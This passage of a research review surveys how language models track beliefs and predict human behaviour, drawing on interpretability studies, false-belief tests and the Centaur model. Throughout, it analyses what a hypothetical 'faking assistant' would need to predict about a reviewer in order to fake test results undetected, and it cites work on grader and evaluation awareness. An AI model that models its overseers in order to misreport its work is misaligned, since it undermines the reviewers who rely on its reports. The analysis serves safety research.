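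Models represent stated and inferred beliefs in largely the same slot. Steele and colleagues found one slice using only stories with stated beliefs and another using only stories with inferred beliefs, then tested each slice on the other kind of story. In base models, which have had no fine-tuning, a slice had 74 to 97 percent as much effect on the other kind as on its own. The two slices share about three of their eight directions. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the stated-belief slice kept only 47 percent of its effect when tested on inferred beliefs, while the inferred-belief slice kept 89 percent when tested on stated ones. Fine-tuning may have added something specific to inference in that model, but a fine-tuned OLMo-2 showed no such gap.

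The models take the colour from what the character saw, unless the story states the belief outright. When the experimenters changed which painter Carol sees, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99 percent of the stories, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B did so about as often. When the story stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw left the answer unchanged in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

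Stories can combine the two routes. In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini read what a character believed about an object's colour, then an account of someone repainting it. The model switched its answer to the new colour 91 percent of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the old colour 84 percent of the time when the character missed it. To model a reviewer, a language model would have to do roughly the same thing, because the reviewer reads one result in a report and may see another in a rerun.

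### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes a mechanism, called a lookback, that could carry out the inference. A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it cannot prepare an answer to every possible question. Instead, it stores an address next to each useful piece of information. When the question comes, the model forms a pointer that matches one of the addresses, and an attention head fetches the information stored there.

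In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model needs two lookbacks. The first goes from "Carla" and "cup" to a label meaning roughly "the second drink". The second goes from that label to the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the label comes from an odd mistake that the experimenters could produce on demand in Llama-3-70B. They prepared a second story with the characters in the opposite order and with new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the internal state at the last token from the second story into the first:

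- Copying from layers after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the state contains the answer itself.
- Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is the correct answer to neither question.

"Beer" makes sense if the middle layers contain a pointer to the first drink rather than the name of a drink, because in the other story the pointer fetches that story's first drink. Each test used 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results show only how the method works when it succeeds.

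Visibility adds a third lookback. If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model attaches a label to that sentence and later uses the label to fetch information about Bob, which updates its representation of what Carla knows. Exactly what this lookback fetches is uncertain. Steele and colleagues propose that it carries inferred beliefs to the slot. But they showed the dependence on visibility by changing the text and did not locate the circuit, so the link between the two accounts is still a hypothesis.

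### The router

The slot holds both facts and beliefs. It records "blue" or "red" without recording whether the colour comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Steele and colleagues found the slice using questions about Anna's belief, then swapped it in questions about the real cup. The swap had 89 to 95 percent of its usual effect, although in OLMo-2 the transfer from reality to belief was slightly lower, at 85 percent. The result also held when the stories used materials instead of colours.

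A probe on the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could tell perfectly whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause, so the network does contain this information. But the slice that controls the colour in the answer doesn't select between the two clauses.

The model selects between the real colour and the believed one at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues found this by copying in a slice from a separate text about another object in another colour. For example, the model normally completes "The cup is" with the real colour, red. When the experimenters inserted a slice from a text in which someone believes that a hat is green, the answer became "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. This suggests that the slice carried the choice of belief over reality, not the colour green. The reverse swap, from belief to reality, also worked. Both swaps worked in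 every test item, and the answer was never the colour from the other text.

The models have separate routers for belief and reality. Substituting one for the other recovered at most 28 percent of the effect. The models also rely on both routers in ordinary use. Erasing the belief router from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2 cut accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, and erasing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100 percent to 2 percent. Erasing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference.

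A router found with the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not just detect one verb. One control failed in the Qwen models, where inserting a belief slice into a question already about belief partly disrupted the answer, when it should have changed nothing. The inserted slices may therefore contain more than an instruction to use the belief.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a similar division in Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Their AI research system found that removing one attention head cut accuracy about a character's stated belief from 86 to 34 percent but preserved most of the accuracy about the real fact. Removing three other heads cut accuracy about the fact from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy about the belief to 100 percent. This is weaker evidence of belief tracking, because the model could get the belief right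 by copying from the prompt. The prompts mentioned the believed value but not the true one, which the model had to recall from pretraining.

### What a later policy could reuse

These results are encouraging for the reply from pretrained knowledge. The slot is small, it changes the model's answers, and fine-tuning seems to leave it in place. In Qwen2.5-7B, the slots found before and after instruction tuning match about as closely as the slots found by repeated searches in one model. A belief about another person's belief may not need a second slot. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers what Anna thinks Ben thinks, it uses largely the same slot as for a simple belief. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, however, the nested question had its own router.

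The same mechanism also handles contexts that have nothing to do with minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied paintings, dreams, films, yesterday and hypothetical situations as well as beliefs, in three models of about 3 billion parameters. A routing slice trained on one kind of context changed the answer in 79 to 92 percent of cases when applied to the others. A policy that needs to represent what is true according to the reviewer might therefore use a general mechanism for "according to", which is useful for predicting many kinds of pretraining text. This mechanism is only a small part of an observer model, because it tracks a value under a given point of view but doesn't predict which tests someone will rerun.

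Being small does not make the slot as cheap to point to as an entry in Carlsmith's database, where 50 bits were more than enough. Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers at each token, so writing out eight directions takes

$$8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$$

numbers, or about 260,000 bits at eight bits each. This is a crude upper limit on one part of the connection, and the true cost could be far lower. The weights that already read the slot when the model answers a question about Anna contain the directions, and a new policy that reuses those weights does not have to store them again. None of these experiments tests whether training finds such a short route.

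A model may also use different representations to report a belief and to act on it. The companion paper gave models a rule for sorting objects, with blue and green ones going to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one slice changed the reported colour in every case but never changed who received the object. Swapping a second slice changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32 percent of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the reporting slice also changed the recipient in about half the cases. Experimenters who look for a representation of the reviewer's belief by asking what someone believes may therefore miss the one that a faking assistant needs to guide its decisions.

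An observer model also has to predict actions, but the experiments on Anna's cup test only beliefs. In the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, older models often had trouble inferring what a character would do from what the character believed. When a character had missed a change, GPT-4 stated the character's belief correctly 98 percent of the time but predicted the resulting action only 81 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 69 and 19 percent. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the two abilities still need separate tests.

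### From story characters to real observers

Anna is a character in a text, whereas a reviewer reads the model's own output and may never appear in the text. The closest research on real observers is about users, and it mostly measures what kind of person a model infers the user to be.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracted a compact description of the user from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One copy of the model read a conversation. A second copy received only a multiple-choice question about the user and 128 numbers taken from the first copy's internal state. Training adjusted how those numbers were read out of the first copy and inserted into the second, until both gave the same answers. Training used about 50,000 conversations and added weights equal to roughly 0.01 percent of the model.

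Editing the 128 numbers could also change what a model took its user to be. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed the targeted answer in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the same method applied to the full internal state and 13 percent for random edits. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other attributes changed 37 percent of the time. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether a model refused the same harmful request. Representations of a real user can therefore influence behaviour, but none of the study's 13 attributes, which included education, gender and trust in AI, described what the user had seen or falsely believed.

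Findings from stories may not carry over to real settings. In the same study, probes trained on prompts with explicit clues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Stories can also state beliefs explicitly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", but a model is rarely told what a reviewer will miss.

A model's general knowledge of people may also mislead it about its actual observer. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often assume that people asking for personal advice want validation. Shifting the models' internal representations of such assumptions made them less sycophantic. People in the study expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person, even for the same question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that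 models miss this difference because they learned from conversations between humans. A detection-sensitive policy could misjudge its reviewer in the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also offers some evidence about graders, summarising Anthropic's findings on two of its models. A monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second finding matters more because it means the representation was helping the model score well. That finding does not show whether the representation includes what the grader can see.

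Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* use a language model to translate activations into plain text. In a test where Claude could blackmail someone, one translation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had voiced no suspicion. This is evidence of evaluation awareness, but a model can recognize that it is being tested without tracking what any particular observer knows.

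No published experiment appears to have tested whether the slot and router that handle Anna's belief also represent what a model's own user or grader believes. An experiment could show a coding agent a failed test and a reviewer's log that omits the failure, then ask what the reviewer thinks happened. If erasing the router identified in the story about Anna's cup made the agent give the true result instead of the reviewer's belief, the model would be using that router in both cases. A grader that the prompt never mentions would be harder to study. Lookbacks fetch information from earlier in the text, so if nothing there describes the grader, anything the model knows about the grader's habits must come from the model's weights.

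## When belief tracking appears during pretraining

The experiments on Anna's cup examined the internals of finished models. For pretraining to have produced the observer model, belief tracking has to appear before fine-tuning starts, and it has to work in stories that don't spell out who believes what. Researchers can check this in open model families such as OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish copies of the weights from various points in training, called checkpoints.

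### The false-belief task

Most of the tests are based on an experiment from the early 1980s. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is at the playground, then asked where he would look for it. As Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard, but 57 percent of children aged four to six did, and 86 percent of those aged six to nine.

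In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues published a version of the false-belief test for language models. In one story, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine, and the text ends at "David goes to get the wine from the". A model that tracks David's belief should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In a matching version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge".

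Some versions end with "David thinks the wine is in the" instead. Unlike "goes to get", the word "thinks" is a cue that the question is about a belief. The stories also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so a model can't do well by repeating the one mentioned last. The 12 stories have 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages, and guessing would get half of them right.

The version without the cue is closer to the coding example, because the faking assistant has to predict what its reviewer will do.

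### Size and tokens

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the 192 passages to checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models with up to 12 billion. The Pythia models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

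Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved at belief tracking, mostly towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its 4 trillion tokens, so neither size nor a large amount of text was enough by itself. A statistical analysis of all the results also found that extra parameters helped more when a model had seen more tokens. The two families also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tokens. The late improvement within single OLMo 2 models is better evidence of that effect.

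Simpler abilities came first. OLMo 2 13B learned to complete "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" before it could say where David would look for it, and it remained better at the easier question. Grammar came even earlier. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B passed 80 percent on a grammar benchmark within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion, about the length of Pythia's entire pretraining, to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Other figures in the same paper imply a much larger gap, so only the order is certain.

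### What "thinks" does to the answer

For most of pretraining, the OLMo 2 models did worse than chance on false-belief passages when the last sentence lacked the cue "thinks". Averaged over all its checkpoints, the 13-billion-parameter model got 67.5 percent of these passages right with the cue, but only 29.5 percent without it. Chance is 50 percent, so without the cue the model usually predicted that David would go to the fridge, where the wine really was. By the end of pretraining, it scored slightly above chance even without the cue.

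Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the last pretraining checkpoint of each OLMo 2 model, including one with 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret when converted into how often each model chose the old location, which is the garage in David's story. That answer is correct only if David missed the move.

| OLMo 2 model | "Goes to get", David missed the move | "Goes to get", David watched | "Thinks", David missed the move | "Thinks", David watched |
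|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

If a model tracks what David saw, its answers should depend on whether he watched. Without the cue, the difference between the two cases grows from 2 percentage points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. This is good evidence that larger models use what David saw, although each percentage comes from only 48 passages.

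When the prompt uses "thinks", OLMo 2 13B scores 94 percent on false beliefs, but it also chooses the old location 81 percent of the time when David has watched the wine being moved. Much of its high score therefore comes from a general tendency to treat whatever someone "thinks" as out of date. A faking assistant with this tendency would be easy to catch, because it would fake the results of tests that the reviewer had already seen fail.

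The same tendency makes the late improvement in pretraining harder to interpret. Rivière and colleagues found that when OLMo 2 13B suddenly got better at false beliefs without the cue, it also suddenly got worse at true beliefs with the cue. Both changes are shifts towards the old location, so some of the apparent emergence of belief tracking may be a growing preference for that answer. That preference can't explain all of it, since without the cue the finished model rarely chooses the old location when David has watched.

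Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the tendency directly. In a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on passages with "thinks" and on otherwise identical passages without it. Adding this difference to the activations on passages without the word made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. They computed the difference from 11 of the stories and tested it on the twelfth, so it doesn't just encode the details of one story.

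A model could reasonably learn this because people tend to say "Alex knows" when Alex is right and "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong. The verb also influences human readers. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 613 people with 41 open models on the same passages, and "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected the average model. What David had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

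### Why studies put the threshold in different places

Trott and colleagues' survey of 41 models from five families suggests that belief tracking improves gradually with model size. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score about 8 percentage points higher. The models averaged 56.4 percent, and the best scored 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. In 14 of the models, the answers depended reliably on what the character had seen. The number of training tokens made no significant difference by itself, which is consistent with the checkpoint results, where extra tokens helped large models but not small ones.

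Steele and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used stories like the one in which Carol sees only one of the two people who paint the cup. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed in different ways. For example, Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the last colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters passed, whichever painter acted last.

One of the models that passed belongs to the OLMo family, but in the passages about people like David, OLMo 2 7B wrongly predicted where the character would go in 46 of 48 cases when there was no cue and the character had missed the move. The most likely reason is the wording. The painting story includes the statement "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" before the question about what Carol thinks. In David's story, the model has to infer from his errand that he missed something, and then predict where he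 will go. A model with seven billion parameters may be able to use an explicit statement of who saw what, but not reliably infer it from events.

Whether a small model shows belief tracking also depends on the prompt. Without examples, Qwen2.5-3B got 87 percent of the painting stories right, but its accuracy depended heavily on who painted last. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the same 87 percent regardless of the order. The smaller model therefore had at least some of the ability but needed help to show it. On a task that required keeping a character's belief separate from a conflicting fact, examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 95 percent but did not help the 3-billion-parameter model, which learned to rely on the order of the sentences.

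The scoring method can matter as much as the task. OLMo 2 13B gets 94 percent on false beliefs with "thinks", but averages 64 percent across its four conditions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also use a strict score, which requires a model to answer correctly both with and without the cue. On true beliefs, this model's strict score can be at most 19 percent. Trott and colleagues tested the released version of the model and calculated word probabilities differently. It scored about 74.5 percent, the highest in their survey. A claim that belief tracking "emerges" at some size is hard to interpret without knowing which score it uses.

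### Belief tracking or shortcuts

An early dispute about such scores followed a study in which GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the tasks, such as making a container transparent, could make models fail. Someone who can't see inside a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, they should see the popcorn. Models that had learned the usual pattern could miss the difference.

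Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that the two sides were often asking different questions. Researchers who report positive results mostly ask whether models give the same answers as people, while critics mostly ask whether models reach those answers in the same way. For example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass the mirror test of self-recognition without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues also warn that the altered tasks may require general reasoning as well as an understanding of beliefs, in which case a failure doesn't show that belief tracking is missing.

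A model could pass the test simply by remembering it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and confirmed that it did not contain the 192 passages. But the passages follow a format that psychologists have used for decades, so the models may have learned how such stories usually go.

Questions about Marta provide some of the clearest evidence of shortcuts. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. But Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B tended to complete sentences like "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with the old location. It was more likely to do so when David held a false belief, even though the question wasn't about him. When they asked who had put the object in its first location, the model favoured the character who had moved it later. It often predicted where David would look but failed to identify who had put the wine there, which is odd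 if it derives David's belief from a coherent representation of events.

The simplicity argument requires only that a detection-sensitive policy's predictions be right often enough for the model to gain from unnoticed misbehaviour, not that the model reason about people the way people do. A shortcut can provide such predictions in familiar situations, and using it may add little complexity because it's already in the weights. Where the shortcut fails, the model gets caught, which lowers the gain g in the odds formula. The altered tasks show how well a model's predictions hold up in unfamiliar situations.

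More recent tests are harder to pass by recognising a familiar story. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one player might be a chef and the other an astronomer. The list contains a word typical of each profession, a word loosely related to both, and a common word related to neither. In one version, the chef knows the other player's profession but the astronomer doesn't, and both know this. The astronomer has no reason to consider cooking, so both should choose the word about astronomy.

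Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, but most of the other 13 models managed it in only 20 to 30 percent of games. The informed player usually failed by ignoring the other player's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to choose the neutral word unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. A coding assistant that made the informed player's mistake would assume its reviewer knew about the failed test and miss opportunities to fake the result.

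Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, object to scoring only a model's final answer, because a model may correctly say that Bob will look for a ball in the box, yet be wrong about where Bob believes Alice thinks it is. In their benchmark, models list all the relevant beliefs in a story, then label beliefs from a given list, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. The best labelling accuracy was about 86 percent. The best score for listing beliefs was about 62 percent, on a measure that penalises both omissions and extra items. Models had particular trouble working out which character had access to which facts.

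The listing score probably understates what models can do, because two competent readers could disagree about which beliefs are worth listing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers for 895 stories. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it by scoring candidate models on 21 stories that people had annotated. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the failures in them don't establish the limits of current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that the difficulty with unequal knowledge isn't inherent to language models.

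### Stating a belief and acting on it

Predicting where someone will look is different from getting them to look in the wrong place. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, measured both abilities with matched tasks. In the question version, a model reads a story and says what the characters believe. In the action version, it gets a list of beliefs the characters should end up with and has to bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms. For instance, the model can give a character a false belief about where a clock is by letting them see it in one room, sending them away and then moving it.

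These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Stated the beliefs correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The four models were similar at stating beliefs but very different at bringing them about. Part of the gap comes from planning, since a model can answer each question separately but has to satisfy all its goals at once when it acts. Planning can't explain GPT-5's results, because it was at least as good at acting as at answering. GPT-5 also failed different tasks in the two versions. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, close to the roughly 269 expected if the two results were unrelated, so its answers about beliefs predict very little about which beliefs it can bring about.

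People did the action version too, with a click-and-drag interface. Their success rate at producing false beliefs was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both people and models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, although the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models. The task measures only ability, because the instructions told the models which beliefs to create.

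Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game even closer to the coding example. An employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting inspections. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their play.

GPT-5 scored about as well as human players. Several weaker models scored much lower, but improved when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round, also about the human level. If a prompt can produce this improvement, a model may need little extra information to base its choice on a prediction about an inspector, at least when it can write the prediction down first.

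The details make this less conclusive. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek's model did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, though both still earned more than before. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable rather than from understanding the employer. Shirking was also a legitimate move, so the result doesn't mean that these models would cut corners at work.

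### What later training adds

Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 13B before and after fine-tuning to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, clearly improved the model's performance on false beliefs without the cue "thinks". With the cue, its accuracy hardly changed, and it still made mistakes about characters who had watched the move.

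Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped the smaller OLMo 2 models most on false beliefs but made the 32-billion-parameter model worse on true ones. Across 17 open models, instruction tuning partly fixed the problem with false beliefs when there was no cue, but training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse. The last finding may be misleading because the test compares the probabilities of two possible next words, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering.

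Instruction tuning produced the largest improvement on questions about beliefs about beliefs. Steele and colleagues asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks when Ben is wrong and Anna knows the truth. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 94 percent. But the base model got nearly everything right when the prompt walked it through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. The model had therefore already learned both steps in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it combine them without help.

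Such abilities can still depend on wording. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88 percent on stories of this kind about what someone believes, but only 57 to 65 percent on those about an object that someone had moved. In the moved-object stories, it mostly chose between the two places by the order in which the text mentioned them. Larger instruction-tuned models passed both versions.

Most of the ability to state beliefs, then, seems to come from pretraining, and later training mainly makes models use it more readily. There is much less evidence about where the ability to act on beliefs comes from, because neither Slater and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues tested the base versions of their models. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may act on beliefs well because developers increasingly train models as agents. If so, some of the knowledge that a detection-sensitive policy needs comes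 from fine-tuning. That wouldn't necessarily raise the extra cost D, since an honest coding agent needs most of the same training to plan its work and report it clearly.

Whether larger models continue to improve depends on the measure. In Trott and colleagues' survey, OLMo 2 13B did better than the 32-billion version, and the larger Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 73.4 percent in a supplementary test. The overall accuracy of these open models therefore seems to level off at around 13 billion parameters, still below human accuracy. But without the cue, David's presence affects the answer more as models grow, up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do better on harder tests, but the studies don't separate the effect of size from that of more data or better fine-tuning.

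## Centaur: how much training turns a text model into a predictor of people

False-belief stories test a narrow kind of prediction, such as where someone will look for a bottle of wine. A faking assistant would also have to anticipate what its reviewer forgets, misreads or doesn't bother to check. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested a pretrained model on a much wider range of human behaviour, then measured how much extra training improved its predictions. They called the improved model Centaur.

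### The data and the adapter

The training data, Psych-101, contains the results of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each record is a transcript of one person's session. In one experiment, for example, people repeatedly choose between four options that give different numbers of points. The transcript gives the instructions, then lists every choice and the points it earned. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making.

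Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and left its weights fixed. They then added low-rank adapters throughout the network. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. With an adapter, the output becomes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where α sets the strength of the adapter. L<sub>1</sub> has only eight columns and L<sub>2</sub> only eight rows, so the adapter can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. All the adapters together amount to 0.15 percent of the base model's parameters, or about 100 million numbers. Training went through the transcripts once and rewarded the model only for predicting the human choices, not the surrounding text. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

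### Before and after training

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person actually made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Untouched Llama | Centaur | Specialised cognitive model |
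|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.92 | 1.65 | None available |

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists use for particular kinds of task, such as choosing between gambles. For new people, Llama assigned a typical choice a probability of about 56 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models and 64 percent for Centaur. Pretraining on text had therefore brought Llama almost level with the specialised models. A 2024 preprint of the paper, *Centaur*, gives separate scores for 32 kinds of task that have a specialised model, and Llama without fine-tuning beat that model on 24 of them.

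The comparison isn't entirely fair. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Llama and Centaur could use the earlier choices of the person they were predicting. But the specialised models had data from other participants in the same experiments, which Llama lacked.

Other kinds of fine-tuning don't produce the same improvement. Binz and colleagues tested three versions of Llama fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, and none predicted people better than the base model. A later study by many of the same researchers found that post-training makes models less human-like across model families and sizes, as Oh and Gobet (2026) note in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. Fine-tuning may only make a model less inclined to answer as a person would, without erasing its knowledge of people.

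### Memory, attention and finding errors

Only a few of the experiments resemble noticing or checking. These are the preprint's scores for the closest ones:

| Task | What the person does | Untouched Llama | Centaur | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-back | Says whether a letter matches the one N steps earlier | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Digit span | Repeats a list of digits from memory | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
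| Recent probes | Says whether an item was in a list just shown | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Go/no-go | Responds to one signal and ignores another | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The comparison model for these tasks only estimates how often people give each answer when a particular answer is correct, so it captures how common mistakes are but not when they happen. Llama's better scores suggest that it can partly predict when people make mistakes, although it may only be recognising which people make more of them. None of the tasks appears to involve checking someone else's work.

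The closest evidence on reviewers comes from a study of programmers. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Centaur on nine earlier studies in which people read code and, for example, predicted its output or rated its readability. Centaur predicted people's answers better overall, scoring 1.63 against Llama's 1.85 (lower is better), and did significantly better in seven of the nine studies. Its training on gambling and memory tasks therefore transferred at least partly to programming.

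Two of the studies asked people to find syntax errors. Centaur scored 0.46 and 0.53 on these studies, compared with 0.62 and 0.66 for Llama. But those scores also include other questions, and error-finding accounts for only 152 of the roughly 25,500 answers across the nine studies. Three more studies used code patterns known to mislead readers. Centaur was better than Llama in one, about equal in another and slightly worse in the third. This mixed result is a notable weakness, because a faking assistant would benefit most from predicting what its reviewer will miss when the code is misleading.

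### What the predictions rely on

Several critics argue that Centaur succeeds mainly by spotting patterns in a person's past choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the choice history was missing.

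Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks. But it predicted significantly better with the full transcript, so it wasn't relying on past choices alone.

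Oh and Gobet examined this more broadly by training 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and testing eight of them on altered transcripts from 27 experiments. On transcripts without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over guessing. When generic phrases such as "a shape" replaced what people had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to predict behavior in most tasks. But a score below chance also means that a model was confidently wrong, so the odd wording may have confused the models as well as removing information.

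An observer model can reasonably use a person's past choices to predict what they will do next. If a reviewer has skipped the slow test ten times, they will probably skip it again. But this approach helps little with a new reviewer, or when the model can't see what the reviewer did before.

Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that a model can be good at predicting one choice at a time and still fail to simulate a whole session, because it no longer has a person's real choices to keep it on track. Binz and colleagues had tried simulating sessions in three experiments by feeding Centaur its own choices. In a two-option gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. An assistant faking a long project would have to predict a series of checks, rather than the single short-range prediction needed to fake one test result.

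*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a more general case against the model. It argues that Centaur never faced severe tests, that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

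A detection-sensitive policy needs only useful predictions, as with shortcuts on false-belief tests, so Centaur's implausible behaviour matters more here than the criticism about explanation. Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to these criticisms, but their paper acknowledges that the data come mostly from Western, educated participants and contain little about differences between individuals.

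### Assuming that people are rational

A model can also be wrong about people in a consistent direction. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict human choices between gambles. Suppose someone can choose between a certain $5 and a 60 percent chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

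When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option worth more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that option. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational, though generally no more accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people chose.

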